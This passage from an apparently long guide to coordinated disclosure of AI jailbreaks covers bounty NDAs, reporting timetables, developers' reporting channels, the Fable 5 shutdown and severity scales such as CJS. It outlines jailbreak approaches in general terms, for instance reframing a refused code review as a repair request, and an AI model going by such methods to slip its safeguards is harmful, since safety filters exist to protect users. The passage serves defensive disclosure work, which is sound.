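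Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects to NDAs like these. Her company, Luta Security, wants bounty platforms to stop requiring them when payment isn't guaranteed, and especially when a programme pays nothing. She asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". She was writing about ordinary bug bounties, but her point applies quite well here. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak qualifies, and OpenAI's April programme promised its full reward only to the first person to succeed. A participant can therefore give up the right to speak and receive no money. Her objection is weaker when the NDA covers a test with a guaranteed fee.

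The argument is older than AI bounties. Bruce Schneier's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* quotes a CSO magazine investigation in which Moussouris and others called the platforms' treatment of disclosure a "perversion". *Everything Old Is New Again*, by the lawyer Kendra Albert, describes coordinated disclosure as a compromise between researchers who wanted to publish flaws at once and companies that feared attacks on unpatched products. Schneier's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) argues that the compromise remains a good idea only while researchers can threaten full disclosure. An NDA with no end date removes that threat. Publishing is riskier with jailbreaks, but a developer that faces no deadline has less reason to fix them quickly.

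Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) proposed a middle course in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers including OpenAI. They accept that NDAs address a serious risk, but they think the current ones protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. They would also allow exceptions for telling government bodies, and for telling other developers about a jailbreak that affects their models.

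The exception for other developers seems the hardest to argue against. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models and only one company is told, the NDA's secrecy exposes the other four companies' users rather than protecting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the present NDAs leave it unclear whether a participant may warn the others. The exception for governments would help with the gap in the US immunity, because researchers could report a dangerous flaw even if they don't suspect that somebody has broken the law.

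Publishing a general description is harder to judge, since even that can point a skilled attacker in the right direction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, as researchers, would also benefit from public credit for their findings. But their proposal isn't unrealistic. They report that Anthropic has since opened a separate programme for jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that help with cyberattacks. It has no NDA, and participants may tell other affected vendors and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. It also pays nothing, so it doesn't show that a developer would pay $35,000 on the same terms. Biological information may justify more caution, since people's biological vulnerabilities can't be patched like software flaws.

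None of this releases a researcher who has already signed. She can ask for an amendment, and she is most likely to get one if she asks before submitting her next finding.

### Storing and deleting artefacts

Some items have to stay locked away for weeks or months. An encrypted drive she owns is a reasonable place for them if her contracts allow it, she keeps the drive offline, and she sets a date to check whether she still needs them. The new employer's laptop is about the worst place, because the company may back it up automatically and could then unintentionally hold a competitor's secrets. She should return her old employer's laptop with everything the employer owns still on it, because wiping it to be tidy could look like hiding something.

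Deleted files can survive in backups, shared folders and chat histories, and a chatbot company may keep a conversation after the user deletes it. She should get advice before deleting anything that matters to a legal dispute or that a contract requires her to keep. A good contract specifies who must return or destroy what, and by when. The Trade Secrets Directive noted that national laws had differed on whether the owner of a stolen secret could demand the return or destruction of files, so it is risky to rely on the law to settle this if the contract doesn't.

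When she returns or deletes an item, she should write down the date and what she did and, where she can, ask the owner to confirm it. She can't delete what she remembers, so the best she can do is stay out of work where she would be likely to use it.

### The case of Peter Williams

A company can store its secrets carefully and still lose them to someone it trusts. Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits and other hacking tools and sells them only to the US government and its allies. It kept its sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, rose to general manager of Trenchant. From 2022 to 2025 he copied tools from that network onto a portable hard drive and sold them to a broker in Russia.

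*United States of America v. Peter Williams* (US Department of Justice, 2025) lists eight trade secrets belonging to two unnamed companies. Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). His contracts with the broker were worth up to $4 million, and he received about $1.3 million. He kept dealing with the broker after the FBI interviewed him about the thefts (US Attorney's Office, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*).

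The size of the loss is less certain. The Justice Department put it at $35 million, and Williams admitted that figure. The journalist Kim Zetter, in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*, traces the figure to Williams's own estimate for only two of the eight tools. The court eventually ordered him to pay the companies $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he already owed.

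Williams may have written some of what he stole. Zetter, in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*, found a reference in the court papers to "code he wrote and sold". If so, writing it gave him no right to sell it. The same usually applies to a red teamer who writes an exploit as part of her job, however much skill she put into it. She holds that knowledge in trust, which means that her employer or client lets her have it for a particular purpose and she has to give it up when that purpose ends.

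Williams argued in his defence that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that he had sold only those he thought least likely to cause harm. But a seller has very little control over what a buyer does next. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker was using his code, and then sold the Russian broker at least one more tool. The US Treasury later identified the buyer as the firm Operation Zero and said it had resold tools to at least one unauthorised user, as Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. A researcher who shares an old client's jailbreak because it seems harmless is making the same kind of guess, even if her reason is much better.

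The comparison is limited because Williams stole for money over several years and wasn't moving into a defensive job. His case doesn't show how often researchers misuse what they learned from earlier clients, and it would be unfair to treat everyone who still has old transcripts as a potential Williams. But the case does show that a senior title is poor evidence that someone can be left unsupervised with exploits. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that some of its tools had leaked, it had Williams oversee the internal investigation.

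That investigation found that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant also fired one of Williams's subordinates, who denied leaking anything, and prosecutors said that Williams stood by while the man took the blame. People who have left or are about to leave are easy to suspect when something goes missing. A dated record of what a researcher returned would give an honest investigator evidence to start from, though it wouldn't prove her innocence.

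## Reporting flaws found before the move

Two items in the invented inventory can't wait until the researcher has settled into her new job. She has told nobody about a jailbreak that works on several developers' models, and she is 60 days into a 90-day embargo on a flaw in open-source software. Coordinated disclosure gives her a procedure for both, but it only works if somebody reads the report. For a jailbreak, finding someone to read it can take longer than writing it.

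### From the first check to a closed case

She should first confirm that the jailbreak still works, using the least harmful output that proves it. The opening lines of a forbidden answer are often enough, and she can pick a question whose answer is already in textbooks. The developer may dismiss such a mild example as trivial, but she can hand over the method and let its safety team try worse questions under its own controls. She should also record the model version, the date and how often the jailbreak worked, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March requires one type of attack, in which an attacker's text hijacks somebody's AI agent, to work at least half the time.

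Then she needs a list of everyone the flaw affects. She knows that several developers' models are vulnerable. Other models may be too, but testing them all would create more harmful output and might break more companies' terms of use, so she can describe the jailbreak to their developers and let them test it. Many businesses have probably built products on the vulnerable models. She shouldn't write to them, because every extra reader could leak the prompt and the developer is better placed to block it. Open-weight models are harder to fix, because releasing a repaired version doesn't change the old copies people keep using.

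She should read a channel's terms before she sends anything through it. The bounty NDAs are the strictest, but ordinary policies can restrict her too. The December 2025 version of Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy, which covers flaws in its computer systems, asks reporters not to even tell a third party that a flaw exists before the company gives written notice. If she accepted terms like that for the jailbreak, she couldn't warn the other developers. The simplest precaution is to write to all the developers on the same day.

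Her first message should leave out the prompt, because she doesn't know who reads a shared inbox. It can name the model, the type of harm and the success rate, and ask for a secure way to send the rest. She can tell each developer that others have received the same report without naming them, since naming them would reveal which competitors have an unfixed flaw.

The report also needs a deadline. Lent and colleagues' 60 to 90 days is a reasonable default, but she has to decide what she will do when the time runs out. Someone who reports a software bug can threaten to publish everything, but she can't responsibly do that with a working jailbreak. She should commit to something she is willing to do, such as publishing a general description.

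If nobody answers within a week, she should send one reminder and try another contact, perhaps a named member of the safety team. After that, an outside coordinator or a government institute can follow up on her behalf. Posting on social media would get attention faster, but it would also alert people who want to use the jailbreak.

Before she closes the case, she should ask each developer whether its change blocks the method or only her wording. One retest with the same mild question is enough, if the terms allow it. Some developers will never tell her. Marking those cases "resolved" would be a guess, so she can close the file with a note that the developer knew about the flaw by a certain date and that she can't say whether it fixed it.

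### A timetable for the two flaws

Suppose she makes her plan on Monday 2 November 2026 and starts work two weeks later.

| Date | Unreported jailbreak | Embargoed open-source flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | | She reports it; the 90-day embargo begins |
| 2 November | Confirm it with mild outputs; draft the report | Ask the maintainers about progress; give them a private email address |
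| 4 November | Write to every affected developer, including the future employer if its model is vulnerable | |
| 11 November | Send reminders; try a second route | |
| 13 November | Pass unanswered reports to a coordinator; delete artefacts nobody needs | Confirm the publication date, or agree a new one |
| 16 November, first day of the job | Tell the manager that a private disclosure is open | Tell the manager that a second one is open, without naming the software |
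| 2 December | | The embargo ends; publish with the maintainers |
| 4 January 2027 | Ask each developer for a progress report, about 60 days in | |
| 2 February 2027 | 90 days: publish a general description, or agree an extension; close the case | |

The developers will have had the jailbreak for only 12 days when she starts her new job, so most of the case will run while she is employed there. Before she starts, she should ask the new employer for written permission to finish both cases privately, from her own email account and without direction from the company. If the employer refuses, she should hand both cases to a coordinator by the 13th and withdraw from them.

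The open-source embargo will take her less work. If the maintainers want another two weeks, they probably have a good reason, and she should normally agree. But if attackers start using the flaw before 2 December, secrecy no longer protects users much, and she should press the maintainers to warn people even if the patch isn't ready.

### When the new employer is affected, or is a rival

If the new employer's model has the flaw, she should send the report before she starts, through the same channel any outsider would use. That leaves a dated record that the company received it no earlier than its competitors did. Once she has joined, she can help with the repair, because she found the jailbreak herself and hasn't promised anyone to keep it confidential. She shouldn't grade the severity of her own report or take a bounty for it. She also shouldn't decide when the company has had enough time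 to fix the flaw, since few people would hold a new employer to a public deadline during their probation. A coordinator can manage the deadline instead, and can receive the other developers' replies so that she doesn't learn how far along a competitor's repair is.

The decision is harder when her employer has checked its own model, found no problem, and competes with a developer whose model is still open to the jailbreak. Her colleagues would find the technique useful for testing, and someone in sales might also want to use it. She may be legally free to share it, but doing so would give her employer a working attack on a competitor's product without making any users safer. She should wait until the flaw is fixed or ask the affected developer before sharing it. Until then, her manager needs to know only that she has an open case and which work she must stay out of.

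### Where developers accept jailbreak reports

The largest survey of reporting channels is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Woods and Li (2025) of the University of Edinburgh. It covers 264 companies from nine categories of AI product listed by Gartner, a market research firm. The researchers looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, on its website and in a standard file that many sites use to publish security contacts. They found no channel for 96 of the companies (36%).

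The researchers sorted the other 168 companies' policies into standard elements such as scope and safe harbour, then searched for anything about AI. Only 48 companies, 18% of the full sample, mentioned AI flaws. To check consistency, two of the researchers separately coded 100 passages from those policies, and they agreed closely. The team also traced old versions of the policies through web archives and compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents and 260 academic articles.

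Piao and colleagues describe 46 companies as proactive, meaning they state which reports of AI flaws they want. Another 115 are silent on the subject, and 103 are restrictive, meaning they reject such reports or have no reporting channel. Scope depends heavily on the type of flaw. Policies usually accept reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read (71% in scope), and model extraction, which is copying a model by querying it (90%). The figure for jailbreaking is 27%. The study measures what companies publish, not how they treat the reports they receive, and some developers have opened new channels since.

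Barton-Cooper and Gleave checked the largest developers in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI will consider a flaw case by case if it leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. Both companies' private bounties cover universal biological jailbreaks, and Anthropic grades submissions to its bounty on an internal rubric. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, run on HackerOne, is open to anyone.

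| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty for universal biological jailbreaks; a content-report form for others | NDA and application for the bounty |
| Anthropic | Private bounty; open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; a user-safety email address | NDA and application for the bounty; no payment in the open programme |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal-complaint form inside its products | No way to describe the method; no promise of action |
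| Meta | No dedicated route | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A safety email address | Its bounty excludes model issues |

Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programmes because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In a 2024 copy of its bounty rules on Bugcrowd, OpenAI similarly said that safety problems aren't discrete bugs that can be fixed directly, and it sent people to a form instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fixes needn't take so long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

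Google is right that the underlying weakness may last for years, which is a reason to set a longer deadline or to pay for something other than a finished fix. It doesn't justify making researchers report a dangerous jailbreak with a thumbs-down button. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried that button and got no acknowledgement.

### Reports that got no useful answer

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that overwork isn't the only reason companies fail to respond. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting risks because the record could help people who sue it. That may be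 a factor, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that it was SpaceXAI's reason.

Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University had mixed results reporting a jailbreak that worked, to varying degrees, on models from three developers. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) says he wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May without getting meaningful feedback. He then emailed individual safety researchers whose addresses he found on Anthropic's papers, and one took a detailed report and promised to circulate it. Google didn't reply to two reports he sent through the Gemini app. OpenAI, by contrast, responded within days after he used its content-report form on 20 May. He then supplied a full transcript, which the support team passed to the people responsible.

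Both accounts come from the people who sent the reports, and two cases can't establish how often developers ignore reports. But they suggest that strong evidence won't get a report read if it goes to a neglected inbox. Rivasseau's workaround also depends on having the time and confidence to write to strangers. Gleave has contacts at several developers through FAR.AI, which most people who find a jailbreak don't have. The second route may be the one that works, which is one reason for the researcher in the inventory to start on 4 November.

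### Standard reports and shared coordination

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a more orderly system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report, so that a developer could reproduce the problem and compare it with others without a long exchange of emails. Researchers would also follow rules of engagement, such as avoiding harm to real users. In return, developers would open disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everybody the flaw affects.

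The shared infrastructure would help most with transferable jailbreaks. The researcher now has to find a contact at each company, track each company's terms, and avoid telling one company about another's weakness. Standard forms would help less if the recipients didn't read them, but a coordinator could do all of this work and continue it after she changed jobs.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the US, has handled reports of flaws in ordinary software since 1988. It works with the affected vendors on fixes and manages embargoes and public advisories. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that routes reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it early-stage and note that it depends on whether developers choose to engage. SpaceXAI, for example, could receive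 a report through FLARE-AI and not respond.

They would like to see a clearing house for AI that grades every report against one standard, notifies all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and publishes how long each developer takes. Developers would share the cost of the bounties. The published figures might be the most useful part, since a company that ignores reports now faces no visible consequences. The clearing house would also hold working jailbreaks against every major model, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. That risk seems manageable, but whoever builds the clearing house should plan for it from the beginning.

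On 13 November, FLARE-AI is a sensible backup for reporting the jailbreak in the inventory. She should ask beforehand who will see the prompt and what deadline CERT/CC will apply, in case CERT/CC plans to publish before she does.

### Amazon's report on Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, with filters to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's filters. When they gave it insecure code, it refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked for something closer to a repair.

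Accounts of what Amazon did next differ. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Amazon's approach looks more deliberate in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. It is also uncertain how much warning Anthropic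 had, since Fortune (2026) reported on 15 June that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted the company.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the US and those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

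Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. In fuller results that Anthropic published on 30 June, all eight models it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the only exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, read the report at Anthropic's request and thought the model had done ordinary defensive work. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic passage quoted in Willison (2026).

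Officials saw more danger in the method. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a China-linked group of using the same method, though the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic disputed the claim and said officials had never raised it, according to Financial Express.

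After a first round of talks stalled, the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

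The public evidence suggests that the shutdown was out of proportion to the flaw, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or people it consulted. The timing is easier to judge. If Amazon began testing when Fable came out, Anthropic had the report for at most two days before officials heard about it. That was too little time to finish and test a repair, but enough to reply and start work on one.

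The episode also had some good results. Anthropic built the new filter within 18 days, which partly supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave in their argument with Google, at least for a single technique. It also opened the cyber jailbreak programme and set up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Ordinary reporting might never have produced those. But users lost the model for more than two weeks, and the next company that finds a narrow jailbreak may hesitate to report it to anyone.

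### When to tell a government

Sometimes the law or a contract determines who must be told about a flaw. A tester whose client is a government institute has to report to it, and a developer may have made its own promises. Anthropic, for example, has committed to notifying the US government of significant jailbreaks.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. This duty doesn't apply to the researcher in the inventory, though she may report voluntarily. It could matter for the open-source flaw if attackers found it and a company sold a product containing it. It is doubtful that the duty covers jailbreaks. The Act covers hardware and software products and the remote processing they depend on, so a phone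 app that relies on a hosted model seems more likely to qualify than a chatbot on a website. A lawyer could also argue that a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer hasn't suffered a security breach.

Where no rule applies, she has to weigh what the government could do that the developer can't. The case for telling the government is strong when somebody is already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm, because officials can warn other targets and look for the attacker. It is also strong when the possible harm is extreme and the developer doesn't respond. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI would have met that standard within a week or two, since it concerned a chemical weapon and he had heard back only from an automated system. A developer that lies about a flaw also loses much of its claim to deal with it before the government is told.

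The case for going to officials is much weaker when the developer has answered and is working on a repair. Officials can't retrain a model, but they may order the company to withdraw it before anyone has established how serious the jailbreak is. Going to them at that stage bypasses the people who can fix the flaw and makes the outcome depend on politics, which in Anthropic's case included an existing quarrel with the administration.

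One reasonable objection is that developers rate the severity of flaws in their own systems and have an interest in calling them minor, so a government that hears only from developers will hear mostly reassurance. That is a good reason to routinely send a copy of serious findings to a technical body such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute, but it doesn't justify a chief executive phoning a cabinet secretary.

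She should tell the developers about her own jailbreak before anyone else, or at the same time if people are already in danger. If she goes to a government body, she should choose one with technical staff, tell it what the developers already know, and say whether weaker or freely available models give the same answers. That comparison was central to the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic outlined it on the day of the order, but published model-by-model results only when the government lifted the controls. If she can, she should go to the government body before 16 November, because once she works for a competitor, officials may reasonably wonder whose interests she represents. The same question applies to Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models.

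### Flaws that developers' tools find in other people's software

A researcher who joins an AI developer may soon be reporting flaws for her new employer while still waiting for answers to reports she sent before the move. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) covers flaws that the company finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software that it has permission to test. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is broader. It covers both open-source and commercial software, including problems that employees come across while using another company's product.

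Anthropic and OpenAI both tell the vendor or maintainer privately first. Anthropic normally allows 90 days before it publishes details, while OpenAI set no fixed deadline when it announced its policy in June 2025. Having no deadline puts less pressure on overworked volunteers, but a deadline gives users some assurance that they will eventually hear about a flaw that nobody has fixed.

The number of reports may matter more than the wording of either policy. According to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026 and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 flaws, 680 projects and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled, but only to about 12%. Some of the remaining flaws are recent, and Anthropic may not hear of every repair. Still, some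 maintainers have asked it to slow down. OpenAI sent maintainers proposed patches along with 304 critical findings from its GPT-6 Cyber model, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. A good patch saves a maintainer work, but someone still has to check it.

Anthropic has also loosened its rules for partners in Project Glasswing, who originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. Since May they may share them with regulators, maintainers and the public if they follow responsible disclosure standards, as Quartz (2026) reports. Participants in the developers' own bounties for biological jailbreaks have no comparable freedom. OpenAI promises people who report flaws in its software that it will agree a disclosure date with them once a fix is in place, but it makes no such promise to participants in its biology bounty.

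The new employer's tools produce thousands of automated findings a year, so they could easily find the same open-source flaw that the researcher has under embargo. If that happens before 2 December, she should let her colleagues report it under the company's policy, without confirming that she recognises it or helping them judge how serious it is. The maintainers will then have two reports of the same flaw and can decide whether to bring the date forward.

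## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

The researcher in the invented inventory plans to publish a general description of her jailbreak on 2 February 2027, 90 days after she reported it. A general description could range from one sentence to most of a research paper. She can add detail later, but she can't withdraw a prompt that people have already copied, so it makes sense to publish too little at first.

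### Six levels of release

She has roughly six options, from least to most revealing.

| What she releases | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of a flaw | A warning that the safeguards are weaker than they look | A reason to search that model |
| Its class | Developers can test their own models for similar flaws | A narrower search |
| Aggregate results, such as success rates | Evidence of how serious the problem is | A guide to the weakest models, if the results name them |
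| Redacted examples | Some proof that the finding is real | Clues, if the structure of the attack is still visible |
| Full artefacts for vetted readers | A few people can reproduce the attack and build defences | Nothing, unless a reader leaks or loses them |
| Full public release | Anyone can check the work and build on it | A working attack |

The order is approximate. Success rates without the models' names may reveal less than a precise description of the class.

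Publicly recording that a flaw exists can be worthwhile even while its details stay secret. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes the company's public ledger of flaws that its models find in other people's software. At first Anthropic publishes only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, but anyone who later sees the file can confirm that it produces the same hash. Once Anthropic has sent its report to the maintainer, it adds the status, the severity and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes.

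A researcher could publish a hash of a file containing a jailbreak on the day she reports the flaw, if her agreements let her mention it at all. She could later prove that she had it by that date. She should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, because otherwise somebody could guess a short prompt and check it against the hash.

Disclosing the class of attack needs more care, because people describe classes in very different amounts of detail. Stating that "the filters are weaker in some languages" gives attackers little information that researchers haven't already published. Naming the language and the kind of request might let a skilled attacker rebuild the method in an afternoon.

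When a researcher publishes a redacted example, blacking out the model's answer keeps dangerous information from readers but doesn't stop them from repeating the attack. To prevent that, she has to black out the prompt, because a screenshot that shows it releases the full jailbreak.

Vetted readers can check a researcher's claims and train filters against the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share such material, and they want members to use it heavily and publish how much they do. A researcher acting alone has to find out for herself who each reader is, why they want the files and where they will keep them. Peer reviewers are hard to vet because they are usually anonymous to her, so she could offer the conference's organisers a demonstration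 instead of putting the prompt in her submission.

### What researchers have released so far

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, avoided much of this difficulty in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark by using attacks that were already public. MLCommons first measures how often a system gives acceptable answers to hazardous requests with no attack applied, then repeats the measurement under attack and reports the difference. A system that gave acceptable answers 95% of the time normally and 80% under attack would have a gap of 15 percentage points.

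The MLCommons results cover 39 anonymized systems. Under attack, 29 of them fell by one grade and six fell by two. These results are good evidence that the problem is widespread, and they give attackers almost no help. But they are also of little use to a hospital choosing a chatbot, because it can't tell which four systems kept their grades.

For version 0.7, MLCommons (2026) prioritized building attack code that other people can audit and rerun. This would make the results much easier to trust, but it would require giving other people access to working attack code, so the main decision becomes who can access it.

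Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, also published aggregate results. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported the results of testing four frontier models with the same attacks under the same conditions. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. The comparison shows that stronger safeguards were possible, which puts more pressure on the developers of the weaker models than a general complaint about jailbreaks would.

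Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe what appears to be the same research, and say that it combined simple, publicly available techniques. A developer may have read about a method and still not know that it works on its latest model. Withholding the prompts from the paper doesn't help that developer. The researcher should send a short report even if the method is already known and she thinks the developer will learn nothing new.

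Waiting needn't prevent publication. Carlini and colleagues held back their 2024 paper until OpenAI had reduced the risk, then published it. A paper on a jailbreak that hasn't yet been fixed could have two versions. The public one would give the class of jailbreak, the success rates and the dates on which the researcher told each developer. The other would add the prompts and transcripts, and would go only to developers and to researchers who identify themselves and agree not to pass it on. Other readers would have to trust the people who had seen the full version, so at least one of those people should have no stake in the result.

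### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

How much to withhold depends on how much damage the jailbreak could do, and people often disagree about that. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 to give developers and governments shared terms for discussing severity. It rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

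An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or for significantly speeding up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A jailbreak scores lower if an expert has to pick the few correct answers out of many wrong ones.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
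- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. Anthropic may raise that level, for instance if no repair is likely soon or if another open flaw makes the jailbreak worse, but it can't lower it. This prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one. The developer could still score itself too leniently on the four axes, so it matters who does the scoring.

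Anthropic illustrates the stop at zero with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free, very widely used logging component. Jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell in December 2021 would have given an attacker a large capability gain, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would provide no gain, because attackers can find the flaw with any scanner.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports other examples from Anthropic, including one at each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a standard database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

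A moving baseline is sensible for decisions about publication. Under it, a finding too dangerous to publish now may be harmless in two years, so a researcher who withholds one should set a date to reconsider. But the baseline could understate the risk of transferable flaws. If the assessor counted other jailbroken models among the attacker's existing tools, a jailbreak that worked on every developer's model would appear to add very little.

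The CJS scale also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. For years US federal agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, although the base scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The government has since switched to an approach that considers exploitation and exposure. The newsletter's author discloses having helped found a rival scoring project for AI, but the criticism is fair. A CJS level can help a researcher judge how dangerous a jailbreak is in general, but she still has to consider what the affected models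 can do.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released its own draft framework for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's. The draft scores jailbreaks from zero to three on four qualities very similar to those Anthropic uses. It is open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The Forum also warns that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful and should be handled through ordinary policies and security ratings. Kumari's *Explained* describes the aim as giving developers a common way to decide which flaws need attention.

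### Scoring one finding twice

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity on these scales even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a specialist spends three months and a lot of computing power finding a jailbreak that helps attackers with several kinds of task. On Anthropic's scale, it scores zero for discoverability if she tells only the developer and the developer trusts her to keep quiet, but gets the full score if she posts it on social media. The other three scores stay the same, so the total rises by the full discoverability score. This raises the severity level only if the total was already close enough to the next level.

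The Forum's draft allows the same comparison on a scale of zero to three:

| Rating | Kept confidential | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 8 |

The final rating doesn't follow from the sum alone, because the Forum also uses capability gain as a floor and a ceiling.

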